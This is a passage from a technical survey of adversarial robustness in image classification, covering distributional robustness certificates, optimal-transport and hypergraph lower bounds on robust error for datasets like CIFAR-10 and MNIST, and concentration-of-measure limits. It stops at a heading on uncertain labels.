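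Randomised smoothing adds a second source of error. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so a test set of 10,000 images would contain up to ten false certificates on average. This second error is negligible compared with the sampling error of the test set.

### A certificate for a whole distribution

In the usual threat model, the attacker can move every input by up to ε. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) instead limits the average size of the changes. The function c(z, z₀) measures the size of the change from example z₀ to z, typically as the squared L2 distance, and the attacker cannot change the label. The Wasserstein distance W(Q, P) is the smallest average change, measured by c, that turns distribution P into distribution Q. The attacker may choose any Q with W(Q, P) ≤ ρ.

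With ρ = 0.25, for instance, an attacker may move every input by 0.5, or move a quarter of them by 1 and leave the rest unchanged. A bound for this attacker therefore also covers the usual attacker with ε = √ρ.

The quantity to bound is the highest average loss that the attacker can cause. Searching over all distributions is hopeless, so Sinha and colleagues replace the limit on cost with a price γ per unit of cost. For each example, the penalised loss is

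$$\phi_\gamma(z_0)=\sup_z\big\{L(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\},$$

the most the attacker can gain after paying. By definition, L(z) ≤ φ_γ(z₀) + γ c(z, z₀) for any move from z₀ to z. Averaging over all the moves, whose average cost is at most ρ, gives

$$\sup_{W(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[L]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_P[\phi_\gamma]\qquad\text{for every }\gamma\ge0.$$

By the duality theorem, the two sides are equal when γ minimises the right-hand side. This replaces the search over distributions with a search over the single number γ, plus a separate maximisation for each example.

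As an illustration, a single example has a loss of 0.5, which rises to 0.5 + u + u² when the attacker moves it a distance u. With γ = 6, the attacker maximises u − 5u², so u = 0.1 and φ is 0.55. For ρ = 0.01, the bound is 6 × 0.01 + 0.55 = 0.61, which equals the true worst loss, reached by moving the example 0.1, the farthest ρ allows. For ρ = 0.25, the same γ gives a bound of 2.05, although the true worst loss is only 1.25. With γ below 1, the attacker's net gain grows without limit as u increases, so the bound is infinite.

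#### Small perturbations and smooth losses

The inequality holds for every ρ, but using it requires finding the true maximum inside φ. If the search finds only a local maximum, φ is too low and the result is no longer an upper bound. The search is reliable when the loss is smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved, and γ is larger than K. The penalty then curves downwards faster than the loss can curve upwards, so the difference has a single peak, which plain gradient ascent finds.

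A high γ corresponds to a small budget. For larger budgets, the best γ falls below K and the search becomes unreliable, but keeping γ high makes the bound too large, as in the example. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at kinks, so no finite K exists, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst change for such networks is NP-hard. They therefore use smooth activations. Even so, the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training images in their MNIST experiment.

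#### The bound from a finite dataset

So far the bound involves the population distribution, which nobody knows. Sinha and colleagues replace it with the average over n training examples and prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), for all parameters θ and all ρ and γ at once,

$$\sup_{W(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[L(\theta;\cdot)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\epsilon_n(t).$$

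The first two terms are easy to compute. The third accounts for having chosen θ on the same data, and for typical losses it grows like the square root of the ratio of the number of parameters to n. For a network with a million parameters and 60,000 training images, that square root is about 4, before any constants. A network that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3, so a guarantee with an error term of 4 is uninformative. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too large for practical security uses. Their plots show the bound close to the measured worst-case loss, but they leave out the third term.

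A separate test set gives a much better bound. The network is fixed before anyone looks at the test data, so an ordinary confidence interval for the average of φ is enough. If γ is also chosen beforehand and the loss never exceeds 5, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error term of about 0.06 for 10,000 test images at 95% confidence.

The result bounds the loss, not the error rate. For cross-entropy loss, a misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the classifier gives the correct class a probability of at most one half. Robust error is therefore at most the worst-case average loss divided by 0.69. A bound of 0.2 on the loss would guarantee at least 71% robust accuracy.

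#### Statistical guarantees from 2026

Sinha's squared cost doesn't match standard adversarial training, in which moves up to ε are free and longer ones are forbidden. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, cover this cost, as well as softer versions that let the attacker exceed ε at a price. Let V be the lowest worst-case loss that any parameters in the model family achieve on the population, and Vₙ the lowest they achieve on n training examples. If the loss lies between 0 and β and changes at a limited rate with the input, then for every s > 0

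$$\Pr\big[V-V_n\ge 2D_n+s\big]\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{2s^2n}{\beta^2}\right)$$

and the same holds for Vₙ − V. With β = 5, n = 50,000 and s = 0.1, the right-hand side is e⁻⁴⁰, so chance hardly matters. Everything depends on Dₙ, which measures how varied the loss functions in the family are. It shrinks as n grows under suitable conditions, but for a large neural network and a realistic dataset it may still be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

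Birrell and Shen also show that parameters that minimise the worst-case loss on the training data come close to minimising it on the population. A second set of results covers attackers who can also give more weight to the examples that raise the loss most, which matches training methods that concentrate on hard examples. These theorems assume that training finds the exact minimum over the parameters and that the attacker finds the exact maximum, but neither happens when training a deep network. They explain why adversarial training should generalise with enough data, but a particular trained network still needs its own certificate. They also apply to one family of models, whereas a limit for every possible classifier has to come from the data alone.

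## How robust could any classifier be, judging by the distances between classes?

If an attacker can turn a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog into the same image, no classifier can label both correctly under attack. Researchers have used this fact to compute upper limits on the robust accuracy of any classifier on a given dataset. For CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets, the limit is 100%, because no two images of different classes are close enough for an attacker to make them identical. The limit falls below 100% only at budgets at least three times larger. The record network, from Bartoldson's group, reached 73.7% at the usual L∞ budget, so the distances between images don't explain why it falls short of 100%.

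### Two classes

Two examples conflict if the attacker can turn both into the same input. With an L2 or L∞ budget of ε, this happens when they are at most 2ε apart, because the attacker can then move both to the point halfway between them. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* states that this requires the input space to contain a midpoint for every pair, which is true of images with continuous pixel values. For other attacks, such as erasing a few pixels, we check directly whether the sets of images reachable from each example overlap.

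Take four cats and four dogs, with these invented distances between them:

| | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Dog 3 | Dog 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Cat 2 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Cat 3 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Cat 4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

Bhagoji and colleagues compute the limit in three steps:

1. Measure the distance from every example of one class to every example of the other.
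2. Replace each distance by 0 if it is at most 2ε and by 1 otherwise.
3. Pair off the two classes, one cat with one dog, so that the average cost is as low as possible.

With a budget of 1, only cat 1 and dog 1 are within 2 of each other. The best pairing matches them, which counts as 0, and the other three pairs count as 1 each, so the average is 3/4. The lowest possible robust error is half the difference between 1 and this average, which is 1/8, or one mistake in eight pictures.

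In general, let X be a random example of one class and X′ a random example of the other, and suppose the classes are equally common. The theorem is

$$\min_f R_\varepsilon(f)=\frac{1-T_\varepsilon}{2},\qquad T_\varepsilon=\min\;\Pr\big[\|X-X'\|>2\varepsilon\big],$$

where the minimum in T runs over all ways of pairing the two distributions. Mathematicians call T an optimal transport cost, because it is the cheapest way to carry one distribution onto the other when short trips are free and long ones cost 1.

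The minimum error also depends on whether conflicts share an example. If the budget rises to 1.3, the threshold becomes 2.6 and there are three conflicts: cat 1 with dog 1, cat 3 with dog 1, and cat 4 with dog 3. But dog 1 can be in only one pair, so the best pairing includes only two of these conflicts, T is 1/2 and the minimum error is 1/4. A classifier achieves this by accepting an error on dog 1, which removes two conflicts, and another on either cat 4 or dog 3.

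This works for any finite dataset with two classes. By a standard theorem on matchings, the largest number of separate conflicting pairs equals the smallest number of examples whose removal leaves no conflicts. Every classifier makes at least that many errors, because it must fail on at least one member of each pair. A classifier built to be correct on all the remaining examples makes exactly that many. Adversarial pruning would delete the same examples before building a nearest-neighbour classifier. The attacker's best strategy is to move both members of each matched pair to their midpoint, whatever the classifier.

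#### Tests on classes 3 and 7

Bhagoji and colleagues applied this to classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images per class. In CIFAR-10's standard numbering, these classes are cats and horses. They also trained networks adversarially and attacked them with PGD on the same images.

Under L2 attack, the networks fell further below the limit as the budget grew, and training failed completely beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

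An attacker would need a much larger L2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets to reduce every classifier to guessing. Judging by distance, CIFAR-10 should therefore be the easiest of the three, but training failed on it first. Part of the difference in distance comes from image size, which makes distance a poorer guide to difficulty. A CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values as an MNIST image, and L2 distances grow with the number of values.

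Under L∞ attacks, the limit is even less informative. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it stayed at almost 100% until the budget reached 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image solid grey and the limit drops to 50%. On CIFAR-10, it fell below 100% only at budgets above 0.2, more than six times the usual budget.

### Many classes

With three or more classes, conflicts between pairs of examples are not enough to determine how robust a classifier can be. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a conflict hypergraph. Its nodes are the examples, and each hyperedge is a group of examples, all from different classes, that the attacker can turn into the same input.

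Suppose the classifier may answer at random, and let q be the probability that it labels example v correctly under the worst attack. If a group of examples shares a reachable input, the classifier has to divide a total probability of 1 among their classes at that input. So the q's in the group add up to at most 1. Dai and colleagues prove that these are the only restrictions, which makes the best robust accuracy the solution of a linear program:

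$$\max_q\;\sum_v p_v q_v\qquad\text{subject to}\quad q_v\ge0,\quad\sum_{v\in e}q_v\le1\;\text{ for every conflict }e,$$

where p is the weight of each example. An example on its own also counts as a group, which keeps each q at or below 1.

Take three equally likely examples u, v and w from three classes. If every two of them share a reachable input but all three do not, the classifier can answer 50–50 wherever two overlap. Each q is then 1/2, and the minimum error is 1/2. If all three share an input, the q's add up to at most 1, so the best accuracy is 1/3 and the minimum error is 2/3. (Dai and colleagues print formulas for this example as losses, but the formulas give the accuracies.)

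The first case can arise under L2. If the three examples are all at distance 1 from each other, any two conflict once the attacker's budget reaches 0.5, but the regions the attacker can reach around all three share a point only once the budget reaches about 0.58. For ten examples at distance 1 from each other, the budget must reach 0.67 before all ten regions share a point. The first case can't arise under L∞, because each region is a box, and boxes with parallel sides always share a point if every pair of them overlaps.

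Randomising a classifier's answers can lower its error. In the first case, a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input can protect only one of the three examples, so its error is at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a randomised classifier. Randomness doesn't help when there are only two classes. The limits from the linear program hold for both kinds of classifier, but only randomised ones can always reach them.

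#### The attacker's version of the problem

One can also compute the limit from the attacker's side. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, describe a formulation from 2023 by García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim. The attacker moves the examples of every class within the budget, splitting an example between several destinations if that helps. At each destination, the best classifier names the class with the most weight there. Its accuracy is therefore the sum of these largest weights, and the attacker tries to make this sum small:

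$$\text{best accuracy}=\min_{\tilde\mu}\;\sum_x\max_i\tilde\mu_i(x).$$

Here μ̃ᵢ(x) is the weight of class i at x after the moves, and for continuous distributions an integral replaces the sum.

In the example where only pairs conflict, each of u, v and w sends half its weight of 1/3 to each of its two meeting points. Each meeting point then receives 1/6 from each of two classes, so the sum over the three points is 1/2. If all three can meet, each sends its whole 1/3 to the same point and the sum is 1/3. These sums equal the accuracies from the linear program because the two problems are duals of each other.

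### Bounds for large datasets

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, so there are about 10³⁷ possible groups with one image from each class. Listing all of them is impossible, so Dai and colleagues bound the minimum error from above and below.

The truncated bound keeps only the conflicts among at most m examples. Leaving out constraints makes the classifier's task easier, so the bound can be lower than the true minimum error but never higher. With m = 2, it gives 1/2 in both versions of the three-example case. It can never exceed 1/2, because setting every q to 1/2 satisfies all the pairwise constraints. With ten equally common classes and an attacker with an unlimited budget, the true minimum error is 90%, so truncating at pairs can give a bound that is far too low for large budgets.

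A bound from the other side comes from an old result in graph theory by Caro and Wei. Put the examples in random order and keep each one that comes before all the examples it conflicts with. No two of those kept conflict, so some classifier gets all of them right. An example with d conflicts survives with probability 1/(d + 1). For the eight cats and dogs at a budget of 1.3, the expected number kept is

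$$3\times1+4\times\tfrac12+1\times\tfrac13\approx5.3,$$

so the minimum error is at most 33%, when it is really 25%. Dai and colleagues improve this by weighting the random order with the solution of the pairwise linear program. Examples on which that solution gives up, such as dog 1, then no longer push out others. In this example, the weighted bound is exactly 25%.

A third approach applies the two-class theorem to each of the 45 pairs of classes and combines the results. The bound is valid but much looser, because it assumes that the attacker picks the competing class before seeing the image. An attacker who sees the image first can choose the class that suits it. For example, a particular image of a bird may be easier to pass off as a frog than as a deer.

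The running times for CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 4 show why truncation is attractive:

| Bound on the minimum error | Direction | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between pairs | Lower | 3 minutes |
| Conflicts among up to three | Lower | 2.9 hours |
| Conflicts among up to four | Lower | Unfinished after a day |
| All 45 two-class problems, one after another | Lower | 5.5 minutes |
| Caro–Wei | Upper | 3 minutes |

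#### How much truncation loses

On the full CIFAR-10 training set at a budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million conflicts among three images and 10 million among four. Adding them to the linear program left the bound unchanged. At a budget of 4, there were about a hundred times as many conflicts among more than two images as there were conflicting pairs, and the bound still did not noticeably rise.

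This is because a conflict among three images affects the solution only if the solution for pairs gives them a total probability above 1, as when all three have probability 1/2. If it gives two of them probability 0 and the third probability 1, the total is already 1 and the new constraint has no effect. In the tests, few images had a probability of 1/2 until the budget was large, and few of those belonged to such a group of three. In the problems with only three classes, considering only pairs made no difference until the minimum error passed about 40%.

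The Caro–Wei bound, an upper bound on the minimum error, confirms this. It stayed close to the truncated lower bounds up to a budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, then rose sharply. Below those budgets, the upper and lower bounds together determine the minimum error quite precisely, and a classifier would gain little by randomizing its answers.

Penka (2024) reports in *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* that truncation would significantly underestimate the minimum error on 30 classes of CIFAR-100 and on artificial data with ten heavily overlapping classes. But Dai and colleagues saw no effect from larger conflicts on CIFAR-100. The two findings are compatible if the budgets differ, since larger conflicts matter mainly when many classes overlap at once.

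Penka's method avoids fixing a maximum group size by searching for useful groups:

1. Start with each example as a group of its own.
2. Solve the attacker's linear program using only the groups found so far.
3. Pick groups that the solution uses, and change them by adding, swapping or removing an example.
4. Keep the new groups that fit within the budget, and return to the second step until no more turn up.

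The search is feasible because an optimal solution never needs more groups than there are examples, however many classes there are. Stopping early still gives a valid lower bound on the error, since a missing group only makes the attacker weaker. But the search can get stuck before it reaches the true minimum.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds* also derives cruder bounds for two classes from the Wasserstein distance W, here the average distance in the best pairing of the classes. At most a share W/2ε of the pairs can be more than 2ε apart, so the minimum error is at least

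$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac{W}{2\varepsilon}\Big).$$

This bound requires no graph, but it is uninformative unless 2ε exceeds W. Dai and colleagues report that for every class of CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in another class is at least 8.2. W is at least this large, so the bound is useless for budgets below about 4.1, which is eight times the usual budget.

### Limits on cross-entropy loss

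All these limits concern the error rate, but networks usually train on cross-entropy, which also depends on how confident the network is. García Trillos and García Trillos extend the multi-class limits to cross-entropy and other losses. (Bhagoji's group had published cross-entropy limits for two classes in 2021.) For an attacker with a fixed budget, the constraints stay the same and only the objective changes:

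$$\min_q\;-\sum_v p_v\ln q_v\qquad\text{subject to the same constraints on }q.$$

The old limit also applied to cross-entropy, because −ln q is never smaller than 1 − q, but it was too low. For the four cats and four dogs at a budget of 1, the minimum error is 0.125, while the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.173. A classifier reaches that cross-entropy by giving the correct class a probability of 1/2 for each of the two conflicting pictures and 1 for the rest. At a budget of 1.3, the minimum error is 0.25 and the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.41.

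The classifier that minimises errors also differs from the one that minimises cross-entropy loss. To minimise errors at a budget of 1.3, a classifier should get dog 1 wrong, but giving the right class a probability of zero would make the cross-entropy loss infinite. The loss is lowest when the right class gets a probability of 1/3 for dog 1 and 2/3 for each of the two cats that conflict with it.

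The extension therefore tightens the limit on the loss but leaves the limit on robust accuracy unchanged. The extension can still help to diagnose training, because it gives the lowest loss that adversarial training could reach on a set of images, in the same units as the training loss.

The experiments so far are small. One used three artificial classes of 20 points, and the other used 50 MNIST images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with conflicts among at most two or three images. As expected, the cross-entropy limit was higher than the error limit throughout. Allowing conflicts among three rather than two made little difference at small budgets. At large L∞ budgets the solver did not converge for cross-entropy, so García Trillos and García Trillos suggest using a loss partway between the two. This loss gives a valid limit on cross-entropy that is tighter than the one from the error rate,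 and it can be easier to solve for than cross-entropy itself.

### The gap to trained networks

At ordinary budgets, none of this machinery is necessary, because the smallest distance between classes settles the matter. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured it in the L∞ norm for four datasets. Half the distance between the two closest training images of different classes is the budget at which the first conflict appears:

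| Dataset | Typical budget | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | First conflict in training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

Restricted ImageNet contains the images from a subset of ImageNet's classes. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: two copies of one picture with different labels, and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar cases. One mislabelled duplicate reduces the smallest distance to zero, but the three bad images in SVHN lower the limit on accuracy by at most 0.004 percentage points.

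Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes in a dataset are at least 2r apart, there is a perfectly accurate classifier that is robust up to a budget of r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An attacked image is still at most r from its own class and at least r from every other class, so its classification doesn't change. The proof requires knowing every input that can occur in each class, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that nearly identical images from different classes must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

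Recent networks can be compared with the limit at four budgets:

| Dataset and budget | Limit from distances | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.1 | 100% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 100% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 100% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 100% | 66.1% |

The MNIST networks come from Melis and colleagues (2026), and the CIFAR-10 networks from Bartoldson's group (2024) and Huang's group (2026). Huang's group trained against L∞ attacks, so a network trained for L2 might do better. The limits are for training images and the accuracies for test images, which puts the networks at a slight disadvantage in the comparison. Both limits are 100%, but the networks fall only slightly short of that on MNIST and far short on CIFAR-10.

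At these budgets, the main difficulty is generalisation, as the CIFAR-10 experiment by Schmidt's group suggested. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy for several robust training methods. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gaps for two of the methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalisation, and stresses the amount of training data. The large gains from generated images fit this explanation well.

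At larger budgets, networks fail even on the images they train on. Dai and colleagues trained a large network with TRADES to tell CIFAR-10's planes, birds and ships apart, using 1,000 images of each. At an L2 budget where the best possible classifier would have close to zero error, the network's error on its training images was still about 60%, compared with 67% for guessing. Larger networks helped noticeably only at a budget of 1, the smallest tried. Dai and colleagues also removed the training images that even the best possible classifier can't always get right, in case these were preventing the network from learning the others. At a budget of 3, removing them raised the error over the whole training set from 57% to 64%.

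Certified networks were also far from the limit. For CIFAR-10, the best that Dai and colleagues found on a public ranking in 2023 had errors of 60% at an L2 budget of 1 and 80% at a budget of 2, although the minimum error is zero at both budgets. Current benchmarks mostly use a budget of 0.5, so it is hard to say how much the gap at larger budgets has closed.

A more flexible network or a better optimiser might fit the training images at these large budgets, but that alone would not make the classifier robust on new images. The nearest-class rule in Yang's proof is perfect only because it uses the positions of every possible cat and dog image. With only 50,000 stored images, a new cat can be far from all the stored dogs and still be closer to one of them than to any stored cat, so the rule misclassifies it even without an attack.

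## What do concentration and uncertain labels say about the limit?

Judging by distances alone, a classifier could be perfectly robust on CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets. But that classifier would also make no mistakes on ordinary images, and real classifiers do make mistakes. In some spaces, because of concentration of measure, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs misclassifies some point close to almost every input. Researchers first proved that this effect makes adversarial examples inevitable on certain artificial distributions, then found that it puts almost no limit on robustness for MNIST or CIFAR-10. Limits based on uncertain labels are closer to what trained networks achieve, but they require stronger assumptions.

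### How fast an error region expands

Let E be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and μ(E) the probability that a random input falls in it. The ε-expansion of E, written E_ε, contains every input within distance ε of some point in E. An attacker with budget ε can reach an error from exactly these inputs, so the robust error is μ(E_ε). (This definition compares the classifier's answer with the true class of the altered input, not of the original. The two agree as long as no allowed change alters the true class.)

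The concentration function gives the smallest expansion of any region with probability at least α:

$$h(\mu,\alpha,\varepsilon)=\inf\{\mu(E_\varepsilon):\mu(E)\ge\alpha\}$$

A classifier with clean error α therefore has a robust error of at least h(μ, α, ε), no matter which inputs it misclassifies. If this bound is large, no classifier with that clean error can be robust.

For a standard Gaussian cloud and an L2 attacker, the function has an exact formula, Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε), where Φ is again the normal distribution function. It gives these minimum robust errors:

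| L2 budget | Clean error 1% | Clean error 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 26% |
| 2 | 37% | 64% |
| 3 | 75% | 91% |
| 4 | 95% | 99% |

The figures don't depend on the dimension, but distances between points grow with it. In 3,072 dimensions, two random points are typically about 78 apart, so a move of 4 is tiny by comparison.

The region that expands least is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For example, 5% of points have a first coordinate below −1.645. An attacker with a budget of 1 can reach this region from any point whose first coordinate is below −0.645, which is 26% of points. If the errors were scattered across many small regions, the attacker could reach them from even more points.

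### Distributions on which adversarial examples are inevitable

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that tell apart points on two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. They proved that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest misclassified point on it is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n, where μ(E) is the fraction of the inner sphere that is misclassified and n is the dimension. This distance is 0.10 when the error rate is 1%, and only 0.23 when it is one in ten million. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

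One of their networks made no errors on 20 million random points, yet an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever the error rate was large enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. On this data, networks can become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

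A simple quadratic network trained on unlimited data, though, learned a perfect rule here and had no adversarial examples. The same network trained on a million points made errors too rarely for random testing to find any, but well over half of its 500 coefficients were wrong, and an attacker could exploit them.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to every concentrated space. Suppose that any region containing at least half the probability covers more than 99% once it expands by b, and that a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. If at most half of all inputs were within b of an error, the remaining inputs would contain at least half the probability. Expanding that region by b would cover more than 99%, so it would overlap the errors. Some of the remaining inputs would then be within b of an error, which is a contradiction.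 So more than half of all inputs are within b of an error, and expanding again by b shows that more than 99% are within 2b.

Many standard distributions are concentrated in this way, including uniform distributions on spheres and cubes. Another example is any list of n independent values, where the attacker may replace up to b of them. A region E then expands to at least

$$1-\frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\mu(E)}.$$

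For a classifier with 1% error, an attacker can succeed on 99% of inputs by replacing at most 85 of 784 values, or 169 of 3,072. The share falls from 11% to 5.5% because the bound grows only with the square root of the number of values. The formula requires the values to be independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related.

Concentration also holds on groups of rotations, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses this to study convolutional networks with random weights.

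Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, makes an assumption about each class separately. If ν is any other distribution and P the distribution of the class, the assumption is

$$W_2(\nu,P)\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|P)},$$

where W₂ is a Wasserstein distance based on squared moves and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In words, changing the distribution slightly in the statistical sense never requires moving its points far. Gaussian classes satisfy this, and so do the outputs of a generative model that turns Gaussian noise into images smoothly enough. For a classifier with error e on the class, robust accuracy falls rapidly once the L2 budget exceeds σ√(2 ln(1/e)).

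The theorem is weak for photographs because σ must be at least the standard deviation of the class in every direction. Suppose the average brightness of CIFAR-10 images in a class has a standard deviation of 0.12. Along the direction that brightens all 3,072 values equally, the standard deviation in L2 distance is about 6.7. With 5% error, the theorem takes effect only at budgets above 16, more than thirty times the usual 0.5.

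Dohmatob also states an L∞ version in which the critical budget is √n times smaller. This version can't be right as stated. One counterexample is a classifier on standard Gaussian data in 10,000 dimensions that errs when the first coordinate is below −1.645. By the stated formula, an L∞ budget of 0.049 should reduce its robust accuracy to at most 5%. But the attacker can lower the first coordinate by only 0.049, which raises the error from 5% to about 5.5%. The L∞ distance between two points is never more than their L2 distance, but it need not be √n times smaller.

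As the theorem predicts, a network with 98% clean accuracy in Dohmatob's MNIST test lost accuracy slowly at first and then very quickly as the L∞ budget grew. This is weak evidence for concentration, because ordinary training produces fragile networks anyway. Adversarially trained MNIST networks now keep about 95% accuracy at a budget of 0.3.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues show that concentration also helps an attacker who wants the classifier to choose a particular wrong class. In a standard Gaussian space of any dimension, a class region with 10% of the probability lies within a distance of 1.28 of half of all points. The attacker's chosen class can therefore be close to many points even when there are many classes.

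### Measuring concentration with boxes and balls

Whether any of this applies to images depends on their concentration function, which nobody can compute directly. The distribution is unknown, and there are far too many possible error regions to try them all. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, replaced the distribution with a sample of images and searched only regions of a simple shape. For L∞ budgets, the search works as follows:

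1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, so that images in crowded areas come first.
2. Take the most crowded share q of the images and group them into T clusters.
3. Put a box around each cluster, and treat everything outside the boxes as the error region.
4. Adjust q to find the region that expands least while still containing at least a share α of the training images.
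5. Measure the region and its expansion on held-out images.

If the boxes don't overlap, expanding the error region by ε is the same as shrinking each box by ε on every side. For L2 budgets, the error region is a union of balls centred on training images. The algorithm builds it one ball at a time, always adding the ball that expands least.

The held-out images matter because a complicated region can fit the training images too closely, so that its expansion contains a smaller share of them than of new images. With 40 boxes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the expanded region contained 13.7% of the training images but 18.1% of the held-out ones. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a large gap of this kind when they tried regions defined by neural networks. They also chose the number of boxes using the held-out images, so the 18.1% is slightly optimistic too.

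They proved that the result converges to the true concentration function if the number of boxes and the number of images grow together, with at least T⁴ images for T boxes. For 40 boxes, that would be about 2.6 million images. The proof also assumes that the search finds the best region of the permitted shape, which the clustering method doesn't guarantee.

To compare their regions with trained networks, Mahloujifar and colleagues set α to the clean error of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry's group. On MNIST, the best region expanded to 8.3% at a budget of 0.3, and the network's error under attack was 10.7%. They concluded that the network was already close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 29.2% and 53.0%, and concentration couldn't explain the gap.

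### Half-spaces expand less

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched half-spaces instead. A half-space contains every x with w·x + b ≤ 0, for some weights w and offset b. Its L∞ expansion is another half-space,

$$w\cdot x+b\le\varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

so measuring it only requires counting images. The best direction w is one in which the images vary a lot compared with ‖w‖₁, because the attacker's push is then small next to the natural variation.

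Average brightness, the earlier example, is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.12. If a classifier errs on exactly the darkest 5% of images, an L∞ budget of 8/255 raises its robust error to only about 8%, because it changes the average brightness by at most 0.031, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Prescott and colleagues looked for directions with a lower robust error by computing the principal components of the images and raising their entries to various powers. A power above 1 shifts the weight towards fewer pixels.

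Both methods were first tested on standard Gaussian data with 784 dimensions, where the right answer is known. A region with 5% probability expands to at least 26.0% at an L∞ budget of 1. The half-space method found 26.4%, while the older method, which uses boxes, found 89.7%. The older method's estimates evidently depended heavily on the shape of its regions.

The same thing turned out to be true on images:

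| Dataset and budget | Classifier or error region | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | Network from Mądry's group | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| | Boxes | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| | Half-space | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Network from Mądry's group | 12.7% | 53.0% |
| | Boxes, similar clean error | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| | Boxes, lower clean error | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| | Half-space | 5.2% | 6.3% |
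| MNIST, L2 1.5 | Network from Schott and colleagues | 1.0% | 20.0% |
| | Balls | 1.1% | 2.1% |

The apparent closeness on MNIST in 2019 therefore came from searching over unions of boxes. Estimating with half-spaces also takes less data, because half-spaces are simpler than unions of boxes. On CIFAR-10, the estimates stabilized after several thousand training images.

Papers on this subject often call such a number an "intrinsic robustness limit", which is easy to misread. Each region is an example of errors that expand slowly, so the minimum expansion is no larger than the figure in the table, apart from sampling error. Concentration therefore permits at least that much robustness. A better search can only lower the expansion figure and raise the robustness known to be permitted, as happened here. The 2019 paper at one point calls its figures an estimated lower bound on the robust error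 of existing classifiers, but by its own theory they are an upper bound on the concentration function.

For CIFAR-10 classifiers with at least 5% clean error, the best attainable robust accuracy at 8/255 is between about 93.7% and 95%. The upper bound is the highest clean accuracy they can have. The record network from Bartoldson's group has 6.3% clean error and 26.3% robust error, and concentration accounts for very little of the 20-point gap between the two.

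These regions don't provide a usable classifier. To achieve the 6.3%, a classifier would have to answer wrongly inside the half-space and correctly everywhere else, including on every altered image. Building one would require knowing the true class of every possible image. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that training might never find such a classifier.

A 2026 textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise concludes that the sphere theorem probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

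### Errors on images with uncertain labels

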